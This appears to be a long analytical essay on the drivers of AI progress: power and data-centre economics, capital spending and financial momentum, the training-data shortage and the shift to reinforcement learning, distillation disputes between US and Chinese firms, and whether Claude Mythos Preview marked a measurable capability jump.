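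A shortage of power would limit how much work AI does more than it would limit how good the models are. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Much of that fall came from better software, which doesn't require new power lines. But developers and users have used much of the saved energy on harder tasks, some of which take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

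### Load factor in data centres

Three different ratios in a data centre resemble an electric company's load factor:

- the share of hours in which the chips have work to do;
- the share of the chips' maximum arithmetic speed that they achieve while working;
- the average power that the site draws, as a share of its power capacity.

The first measure is the closest to what Insull cared about, and no leading developer publishes it. For the second, Meta reported in 2024 that its chips ran at about 38% to 43% of their maximum speed while training the largest version of Llama 3. That figure is old and is more like the efficiency of an engine than a load factor. The chips were in use nearly all the time, but they spent much of it waiting for data from memory or from one another.

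The IEA's projections allow a rough estimate of the third ratio. An increase from 485 to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year equals an extra 59 gigawatts on average. O'Sullivan reports that the agency expects 120 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity by the end of the decade, so the new sites would draw about 49% of their capacity on average. The figure for a mature site is probably higher, because some of the 120 gigawatts will open during 2030 and run for only part of that year. The IEA notes that operators fill data centres with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first.

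Those oversized connections affect other customers' bills. If a region has spare generating capacity, a steady new customer can bring prices down, as in Chicago. If the utility has to build new capacity for demand that arrives late or never, its other customers may have to pay for it.

AI developers can run training and experiments when customer demand is low, and this flexible work makes up most of Anthropic's computing. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that serving customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, and that it spent several times as much on computing to develop future models. Its chips would therefore probably stay in use through a modest fall in sales.

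### Evidence of momentum

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the combined capital spending (money put into long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion is likely in 2027. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has alone committed to $924 billion of future purchases and a further $152 billion of leases and other obligations that have not yet begun.

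Earlier networks absorbed comparable sums. The technology writer Azeem Azhar told McKenzie in *AI, data centers, and power economics, with Azeem Azhar* that Britain put 6% to 7% of its national income into railways each year from the 1840s to the 1860s. The four companies plan to spend a little over 2% of American national income in 2026, not all of it in America. Without adjusting for inflation, that is still more than the roughly $600 billion in total that Azhar says telecoms companies invested in networks between 1996 and 2001.

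A better sign of momentum is whether companies keep spending after conditions worsen, and October 2026 provided a small test. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after disappointing results, its worst trading day ever. Investors were unhappy about several things, including slower growth in search advertising and the cost of AI. Alphabet still left its 2026 spending plan unchanged and told investors to expect significantly more spending in 2027. Amazon also kept its plan, although its shares fell and its free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, had gone from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

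This is only modest evidence of momentum, because Microsoft's chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply, and a company with more orders than it can fill has good reason to keep building whatever its share price does. A fall in demand would be a much better test, but it has not happened yet.

Contracts hold companies to their plans more firmly. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations in November, of which $70.7 billion fell due within a year. About half of the total falls after 2030. The parts of it known in detail differ a good deal in how firmly they bind the company:

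| Arrangement | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $276.2 billion | Due even if Anthropic does not use the capacity |
| Anthropic Direct leases | $125.2 billion, excluding interest | Five years |
| SpaceX computing | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029, but either side can cancel at 90 days' notice |
| Kentucky campus | Not given | Twenty years |

The first line comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Sean adds that Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity.

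Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November 2026 was the largest on record, with 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is only slightly more than the company's obligations for one year. The offering also added to the system's momentum by giving many new shareholders an interest in continued growth.

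### Evidence of weak momentum

Servers and networking equipment age quickly. Alphabet's finance chief told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on this equipment, which has a useful life of around six years, and the rest on data centres, which last seven to forty years. Insull's power stations could earn money for decades. An AI company that stopped buying chips would soon have old ones, so its position depends on continual spending much more than Insull's did. Its landlords also face a mismatch between the lengths of their contracts. Global Data Center Hub found that some of Anthropic's power agreements run for twenty years, four times as long as its chip leases.

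Some very large commitments are easy to end. Cape Fear Advisors's *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) calculates that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but either party could give notice on the first of them from January 2027 and leave by early April. A further $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements depended on the other company's financing, facilities or approvals, or included termination rights. Anthropic can also move work between makes of chip, which counts against momentum, at least with respect to suppliers.

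Anthropic's revenue is less certain than its bills. Kahn notes that many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contractually promised about $10.8 billion of future business, compared with the $900.9 billion that Anthropic later reported owing. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of a year earlier, but the company has made commitments assuming that rapid growth will continue.

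Suppose a company has revenue of 100, expects it to double every year, and wants to spend half of its revenue on computing. It expects revenue of 400 in two years, so it signs contracts for 200 of computing that year. If revenue instead grows by 40% a year, it will reach only 196. Although its revenue will have almost doubled, the company won't earn enough to pay for its computing, let alone its staff.

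Voters have also been hostile to data centres. Americans voted on 41 local measures about them on 3 November 2026, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

These votes resemble the opposition of London's local authorities to Charles Merz's scheme. But Merz wanted to supply London itself, whereas a data centre developer rejected by one county can try another, so local refusals mostly delay or relocate projects. They would limit the whole system if no place with spare power would accept a data centre. So far, they show that AI companies have been much better at raising money than at winning political consent, which was just as important for Insull.

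### If the money stopped

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes finance and technology as a loop. Finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes greater capability possible, and capability may lead to higher productivity. Expectations of that productivity then bring in more finance. Herrera offers the loop as a way of organising the subject and does not test it. If the description is right, growth speeds up while confidence lasts, and a loss of confidence can spread through the whole loop. The IEA similarly says that investment in data centres has outgrown what companies can pay for from their own resources, so its pace now depends on sentiment in the capital markets.

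Debt could spread one company's financial trouble to others. Cape Fear Advisors describe a financing company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The financing company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom might have to cover the debt it guaranteed. Some companies are less exposed than others. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports a widening gap between Microsoft, whose cash flow was well above expectations, and rivals that rely more on borrowing and selling shares.

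The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is the obvious warning about investment in AI infrastructure. Azhar said that American telecoms companies borrowed $350 to $370 billion while their market was growing by about 7% a year. He thought AI was different because revenue was probably growing faster than infrastructure, and Anthropic's results in 2026 support his view. McKenzie argued that demand often fills the surplus capacity in the decades after a crash. This happened with railways and optical fibre because they last for decades. Data-centre buildings and power lines would also last long enough, but chips with a useful life of six years would not.

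Even so, a financial crash would not make AI much less capable. If chip sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year and few chips have been retired, about 94% of the installed computing capacity is less than three years old. If chips last six years, nearly all of that capacity could run for at least another three. Existing models also cost little to run compared with the revenue they bring in. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, about 15% of its revenue, so somebody would want to keep that business going even if its owners had lost their money. Insull's operating companies kept running after his holding companies collapsed for much the same reason.

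Development of new models is more vulnerable. It uses most of Anthropic's computing budget, earns no revenue until a model is on sale, and is the easiest thing to cut. A crash could therefore nearly stop the rapid growth in training compute within a few quarters, while the public saw little change in the models it already used. Better methods would still bring some progress. A crash might also leave chips idle, and companies that still had cash could rent them cheaply for a very large training run. Google and Microsoft would be well placed to do this, much as Insull was when he bought out weaker competitors.

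Momentum is a reasonable basis for expecting compute to grow steadily for a year or two, because companies have already ordered the chips and begun the buildings. After that, the forecast depends on revenue that nobody has yet earned. The finances don't make a sudden leap in capability much more likely, because money, like chips and buildings, arrives in instalments. A sudden halt in growth is easier to imagine, and smooth growth beforehand would be poor evidence against it.

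## Training data and the turn to reinforcement learning

A developer with enough money can eventually buy more chips, buildings and power, but human writing can't be manufactured. Pretraining depends on that writing, and for years each generation of language models needed far more of it than the last. Researchers estimated well in advance when the supply would run short. Training data is a good test of Hughes's idea of a reverse salient because nobody has to identify the lagging part in hindsight.

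### The forecasts

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, November 2022) forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. It counted about 10 trillion tokens as high quality, roughly half from web pages and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers.

The same six researchers revised the forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024), which estimated supply and demand separately. For supply, they put Google's index at 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. This comes to around 440 trillion tokens, and their median estimate was 510 trillion after allowing for the uncertainty in each figure. They judged only 10% to 40% of this text good enough to use, but developers can train on the same text several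 times. After adjusting for both, they estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

On the demand side, the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would need 300 trillion in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues also projected demand from compute. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations, and the best use of a given amount of compute is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives:

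D = √(20C / 6)

The text needed therefore grows only with the square root of compute. A run of 5 × 10^28 operations would need about 400 trillion tokens, and the researchers expected a run of that size around 2028. Combining the two projections, they estimated a median date of 2028 for using up the stock, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2032. The stock would run out sooner if developers trained smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

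The forecast moved back by more than two years in nineteen months, mostly because researchers had learned more about which text was usable. They found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimated stock fivefold, and that repeating text in training did little harm, which raised it another two to five times. Hardly any of the change came from people writing more.

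By the same formula, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the effective stock. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than that. Even if developers train on several times as much text as the formula gives, they have probably not run out of text in the sense used in the forecasts.

But researchers complained about data long before the stock of text was close to running out. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) collects reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. Some prominent researchers blamed a lack of good data, although leading models were using only about 15 trillion tokens. If they were right, text that could still teach a model something useful was scarce. Others disputed that pretraining had stalled, and the rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during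 2026 supports them.

### From more text to checkable tasks

Filtering and reusing data were the easiest responses. Villalobos and colleagues describe one experiment that got its best results after discarding half of an already cleaned set of web pages. In another, repeating text and adding code made up for losing as much as three-quarters of the text. Developers can also enlarge a model without giving it more data, although the gains eventually level off.

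Paying people to write more would not have helped much. Ten million people typing for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Models produce synthetic text far more cheaply. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But a model trained on its own output also learns its own mistakes. Over several rounds of training, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic unless developers keep mixing in human writing.

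In mathematics, programming and games, a program can check answers and discard the wrong ones. Villalobos and colleagues pointed this out before the first reasoning models appeared, and named synthetic data as one of the most promising ways around the shortage of training data. They could not tell whether synthetic data would work for tasks harder to check.

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a developer collects problems, each with a known answer or a set of tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, working through it at length before answering. A program marks the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The improved model then tries again. People supply the problems and the marking program, but the model writes most of the text it learns from. OpenAI released the first well-known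 models trained heavily in this way, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

This is close to what Hughes meant by turning a reverse salient into a critical problem. An engineer has no direct way to get more good text, but can build more tasks that a program can grade.

An industry grew up to supply those tasks. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies building reinforcement learning environments. An environment gives the model a task in a simulated workplace, such as a web browser or spreadsheet, and tests whether the model has done it. Tamay Besiroglu, who had helped to write both forecasts of the data shortage, left Epoch AI to co-lead one such supplier, Mechanize. Patel also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks the models improved partly because doctors, PhDs and other experts were paid billions of dollars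 for questions and worked answers. Some developers tied suppliers more closely to themselves, as Hughes would have expected. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a large supplier of labelled training data, and hired its chief executive.

Villalobos and colleagues had suggested a test of how serious the data shortage was. Leading laboratories were spending far more on compute than on data, and if data became the bottleneck, this should reverse. That does not seem to have happened. The billions of dollars spent on reinforcement learning tasks are small compared with what the leading developers spend on compute.

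People do not need special training for every program they use at work, and Patel argues that developers would not pay for environments that teach models such skills one at a time if they expected models to learn on the job soon. A commenter replied that enough varied environments might produce general competence, much as pretraining on varied text produced common sense. If Patel is right, purchased environments should bring many small improvements, but if the commenter is right, they could bring a larger one.

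### How Epoch AI estimated the break

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, rising by 15.5 points a year instead of 8.3. Its researchers took the 17 models that had set a record, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025, and fitted two straight lines to their scores, joined at a breakpoint. They tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors.

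Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also used measures that penalise the extra flexibility. The two lines still scored better, with a Bayes factor of 5.7, which would turn even odds into nearly six to one. The size and date of the change are much less certain. When Epoch AI repeated the fit on random resamples of the data, the middle 90% of results ranged from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the change, and from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one. Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve that speeds up without a break.

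METR's time horizons changed in a similar way. Epoch AI estimates that their growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, so a doubling that used to take seven months would take five.

The link to reasoning models comes mainly from a later report, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, using only the earlier data each time, and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. The index, the time horizon and a combined mathematics score showed clear acceleration. Across those three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, though several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures.

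### A jump or a faster trend

The hinged fit cannot show whether capability jumped, because its two lines have to meet. This may also explain why the 90% range for the break ends before OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024.

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate, unconnected lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. It found that the record had risen 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. When o1-preview came out in September 2024, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6. The 4.7-point gap is about nine months of progress at the slower rate. Extended backwards, the lines cross in February 2024. If the fit required the two lines to meet, a jump in September 2024 followed by faster growth would therefore look like a break several months earlier.

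There seems to have been both a jump and a change of slope, and the change of slope soon mattered more. By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the older trend would have been, and the original jump accounted for only about 5 of those points. The jump is also less certain than the change of slope, because Epoch AI's 90% ranges for a new record-setting model in September 2024 overlap considerably, at 133 to 141 points for reasoning models and 127 to 138 for the others.

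Better evidence for a jump comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It released V3 in December 2024, then used reinforcement learning to turn the same pretrained model into R1, which came out less than four weeks later. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7, and their 90% ranges do not overlap. The difference equals about a year of progress on the older trend. Epoch AI estimates that R1's extra training took about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a fifth of what V3 needed. General growth in spending is a poor explanation for the gain, because the company and the pretrained model were the same. However, DeepSeek may have benefited from other companies' models.

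The faster trend could have come partly from reinforcement learning starting small. When a stage uses a tenth of a developer's training compute, the developer can expand it much faster than its chip supply grows. According to Epoch AI's notes, reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as pretraining for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. A slide from xAI implied that it used as much compute as pretraining for Grok 4 that July. The room for such fast expansion should have been running out by then. Yet the index kept rising in a nearly straight line until at least June 2026, so other improvements must have taken over or the returns to reinforcement learning must have been better than sceptics expected.

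### Spending and talent as a rival explanation

In 2024, developers were also putting new AI chips to use, after the supply had grown about sixfold in 2023. They were hiring more researchers, paying experts for training examples, and letting models use more compute while answering. Epoch AI acknowledges that its division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is a proxy for several changes that happened within a few months of each other.

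Scores for non-reasoning models give this explanation some support. Epoch AI's trend line for these models starts with GPT-4, which was so far ahead in March 2023 that the next record, almost a year later, was only 0.3 points higher. That long pause makes the earlier trend look slow. Between February 2024 and February 2025, non-reasoning models improved by 11 points, almost as fast as reasoning models have since. Time horizons fit the same pattern. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon of about 6 minutes in February 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from Anthropic, reached 19 minutes in June and 30 in October, compared with 22 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview.

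Progress did not accelerate on Epoch AI's fourth measure, which is based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. If money and talent alone were responsible for the acceleration on the other three measures, one would expect to see it here too. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not trained them much for such conditions. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where programs can mark the answers. This difference points towards reinforcement learning as a cause, though not very strongly, since there was only about a year of earlier WeirdML data and developers could have spent their extra money on those same subjects.

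The choice of measure may exaggerate the change too. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ because in both, modelling assumptions determine how much ability a point represents. Benchmark makers also choose tests with current models in mind. If reasoning models are especially good at what benchmarks test, an index built from benchmarks will show more acceleration than a typical user would notice.

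Reinforcement learning probably caused a good part of the acceleration, while the increase in chips and staff made it possible to apply the method so quickly. Progress had already begun to speed up before the first reasoning models.

### Was data a reverse salient?

Training data meets most of the conditions for a reverse salient. Researchers named the problem in advance and directed effort to it, and the whole system improved afterwards. The limit also moved, since reinforcement learning needs far less new human text but a great deal of computing to generate attempts, and it works best where someone can write a reliable test.

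Developers had plenty of substitutes for new text, which is the main evidence that data did not set a hard limit on progress. They could filter or repeat existing text, generate more, or enlarge their models, and they turned to reinforcement learning while most of the estimated stock of text was still unused. Data was still holding back progress, so easing that constraint should have given a moderate gain, as it did. The change also took many months, as developers built new tasks and gave reinforcement learning more compute. That would produce a small jump and a longer period of faster growth.

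The forecasters correctly predicted that data would attract investment and that developers would find a way round the shortage. They were less accurate about timing, and they did not predict that progress would speed up. In 2022, they had warned that a shortage might slow it down.

### Distillation and the length of a lead

A developer can avoid much of the work of creating training data through distillation, which involves sending a stronger model many questions, recording its replies, and training another model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Doing it with a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

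The amount of text involved can be small. According to Lawfare, Anthropic complained in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each reply were 1,000 tokens long, the replies would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of a typical pretraining set. They are valuable because they contain worked solutions that a laboratory copying the model would otherwise have to find by trial and error or buy from experts.

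On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since late 2024 and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They described resellers who disguised where requests came from, and prompts designed to make a model narrate the hidden reasoning behind an answer. They also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure excluded the cost of data obtained this way, and that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

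None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* in the state-run Global Times, add that the agencies published no evidence, and cite the ministry's claim that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The ministry defended the practice but did not clearly deny that the six companies had engaged in it. The American agencies accept that distillation is legitimate in research.

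It is harder to establish how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. The agencies called it the core of how these companies build models, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measure its role across the Chinese industry. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reported increasingly sophisticated methods that could weaken American restrictions on chip sales.

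The index gives a rough idea of how long an American lead lasts. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about a month after an American model first scored as high on the index. The delay was nearly seven months for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November and a little over four months for its Kimi K3 in July 2026. These delays are approximate because the scores are uncertain by a few points. The delays have not shrunk steadily, and they reflect published research and the Chinese companies' own work as well as any copying.

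Leads among the top developers are shorter still. The Decoder reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but that the median stay at the top since then has been about seven weeks. Patel suggests that staff changing employers, rumours and reverse engineering stop any one laboratory from pulling far ahead. Distillation also helps followers catch up, especially companies with fewer chips. It does not make a jump at the frontier any smaller, but it can bring followers most of the way to the new level within months, including those that publish their models for anyone to download.

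However, outsiders can distil a model only if they can query it. A developer that sells access to its best model earns revenue but also gives competitors outputs to train on. If it keeps the model to itself, it gives up that revenue but may hold its lead for longer.

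## Claude Mythos Preview, a measured jump in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most powerful model, and decided not to release it to the public. Most attention went to the model's skill at breaking into software, but Anthropic also reported that it was above the trend of its predecessors and published enough figures for outsiders to calculate by how much.

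### Anthropic's own index

The figures appear in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. The card introduced the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes use the same formula, but Anthropic added its own unpublished test results to Epoch AI's public data, for a total of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Few models and benchmarks appear in both datasets, so AECI scores are not comparable with scores on the public index.

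Anthropic took the best score of each of its models and left out any model that did not set a new company record. It then fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier. It did this three times, putting the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. It also repeated the analysis for each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break at release.

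The index is least reliable at the top. If a model scores s on a benchmark, the formula estimates that the model's capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty by an amount proportional to ln(s / (1 − s)). A rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to this logarithm, while a rise from 97% to 98% adds 0.42. A few wrongly marked questions therefore change the estimate about ten times as much when a model has almost solved a benchmark as when it scores near 50%. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and the company acknowledges that the error bars on the model's index score are quite large.

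### About five months of progress

Nine days later Anthropic announced another model, Claude Opus 4.7, and the system card for that model has the most useful figures. Anthropic fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it:

5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

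AI Impacts counted historical jumps only if they were at least ten years ahead of the trend, so Mythos Preview would have had to score 136 points above the trend line to qualify. Its jump was also smaller, in years of progress, than the step from DeepSeek's V3 to R1, which was worth about a year, but the trend was slower then. At the later rate of 14 points a year, that 6.6-point step on the public index would have been worth less than six months too.

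*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview system card, puts the gain higher, at about 8 points. It reads Anthropic's chart as showing about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, a gain that took two months and would earlier have taken six months. Ordinary progress would have brought about 2 of those points in two months, which leaves roughly the same 6 points as before. The eight months in the title come from multiplying the two months by the largest of Anthropic's slope ratios.

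| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

These ratios are a poor measure of a jump. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line covers only two months and one new model, so its slope depends heavily on the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the slope would have been about half as steep, but the discontinuity would have shrunk only from five months to three.

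Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the line, within the error bars of the old trend. It did not affect the ratios, because Anthropic counts only models that set a record.

### Why METR could not confirm the jump

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. METR could not give a more exact figure because, as its results page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

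METR estimates each horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's results. This works well when the test includes many tasks that the model usually fails. But suppose a model succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks (odds of four to one) and the test has hardly any longer tasks. The model's horizon is 32 hours if its odds of success halve each time task length doubles, but only 16 hours if they fall by three-quarters. Only results from longer tasks could show which is right.

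A horizon of 16 hours would not have been a jump, because the old trend predicted 17 to 19 hours by April. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and horizons were doubling every three or four months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the AECI jump into a time horizon of 87 hours, but the conversion assumes that the two measures rise together, so it is not independent evidence of a jump.

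Time horizons seem better for measuring a trend than a single model. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change an individual model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

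### Possible causes

Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to its own researchers. After interviewing the people involved, it concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. It gave external reviewers some details but published none, so others have to take the claim largely on trust. METR's later review of the company offers some support. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR judged that factors unrelated to AI had probably contributed to Anthropic's gains in late 2025.

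Anthropic may also have used more compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed from Anthropic's total supply of chips that Mythos Preview took about 10^27 operations to train. This would be at least ten times as much as most Claude models of 2026 used, but not unusual for the industry. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 in mid-2025, and at fivefold growth a year the largest run would have reached about 1.7 × 10^27 by April 2026. METR, which saw Anthropic's internal figures, found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's faster progress after October 2025. That finding covers a whole year of models, so it does not rule out one unusually large run.

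More compute would also fit with a larger model. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belongs to a new class called Capybara, which is larger than Anthropic's Opus models. Opus 4.7 provides a rough test of whether model size explains the jump. A better training method would probably have improved Opus 4.7 too, unless its training was already too far along, whereas introducing a larger class would not have affected it. Opus 4.7 returned to the old trend line, which favours size as the explanation, but only moderately.

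Size would also explain why the gain came all at once. Developers offer models in a few sizes, and adding a larger one raises the company's best result in a single step. If Anthropic had first released a model sized halfway between Opus and Capybara, the same progress would have looked like two smaller gains.

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in about February 2026, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The similar timing is weak evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview's jump came from a discovery only Anthropic had made. The faster fall doesn't show whether larger models or better methods were responsible, because both reduce the loss.

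The choice of benchmarks may have made the jump look larger or smaller than it was, and Anthropic calls this its greatest uncertainty. The model improved very unevenly. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working attack, and found a major advance. But on two long virology tasks in the system card, Mythos Preview barely improved, scoring 0.81 and 0.94 compared with 0.79 and 0.91 for Opus 4.6. On a test of making language-model training faster, it achieved a 52-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 had achieved 34-fold and Opus 4.5 about 17-fold, so the previous step was larger in proportion. On a task of optimising a small piece of code, Mythos Preview reached a 399-fold speed-up, less than the 427-fold Opus 4.6 had already reached when Anthropic gave it experimental software for using tools. The jump would presumably look bigger in an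 index with more cybersecurity tests and smaller in one made of virology and optimisation tasks like these.

The likeliest explanation is a larger model with better pretraining. The published evidence is too thin to divide the credit between the two.

### Scales without equal units

One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on a thermometer. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Existing measures can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

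The weakness of the Epoch index and Anthropic's version of it is the S-shaped curve in the formula, which determines how many points of capability a given rise in benchmark score is worth. The formula assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from being shifted or stretched, which Lewis doubts. Without that assumption, the scores establish only the order of the models. Lewis accepts that a different curve would leave the index's overall trend largely unchanged and would mainly alter the gaps between individual models. But the jump claimed for Mythos Preview is one of those gaps, so his concession does little to support it.

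His most striking example uses time horizons. If each extra hour of time horizon represents the same gain in capability, then the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was bigger than all the AI progress before Opus 4.5. On the AECI, both models fall on the usual trend line.

The logarithmic scale on which researchers usually plot time horizons doesn't have equal units either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Above and below that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement could look like a leap if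 it carried a model across the range from two to 30 minutes.

Pretraining loss doesn't solve the problem. Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it, and Kaplan points out that the loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

This objection applies less to the five-month figure than to the 5.8 points, because months are equal units and stretching part of the scale moves Mythos Preview and the trend together. But the calculation extends the trend in a straight line past the best earlier score, and a line that is straight on one scale curves on another. Five months is too long if the trend was bending upward, because ordinary progress would have caught up with Mythos Preview sooner, and too short if the trend was flattening. A better measure would be the time until models of the older size matched Mythos Preview, since that requires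 only knowing which model is better.

Another way around the problem is to measure something narrower. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which researchers randomly assigned participants either Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. An hour of work is a proper unit, but this result covers only one task.

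### What later models showed

Later models should have stayed about 6 points above the old trend line if Mythos Preview was a single step, and pulled further away if it began a faster trend. EconoTimes reports that METR's review, which ended in late October 2026, found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and varying the method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

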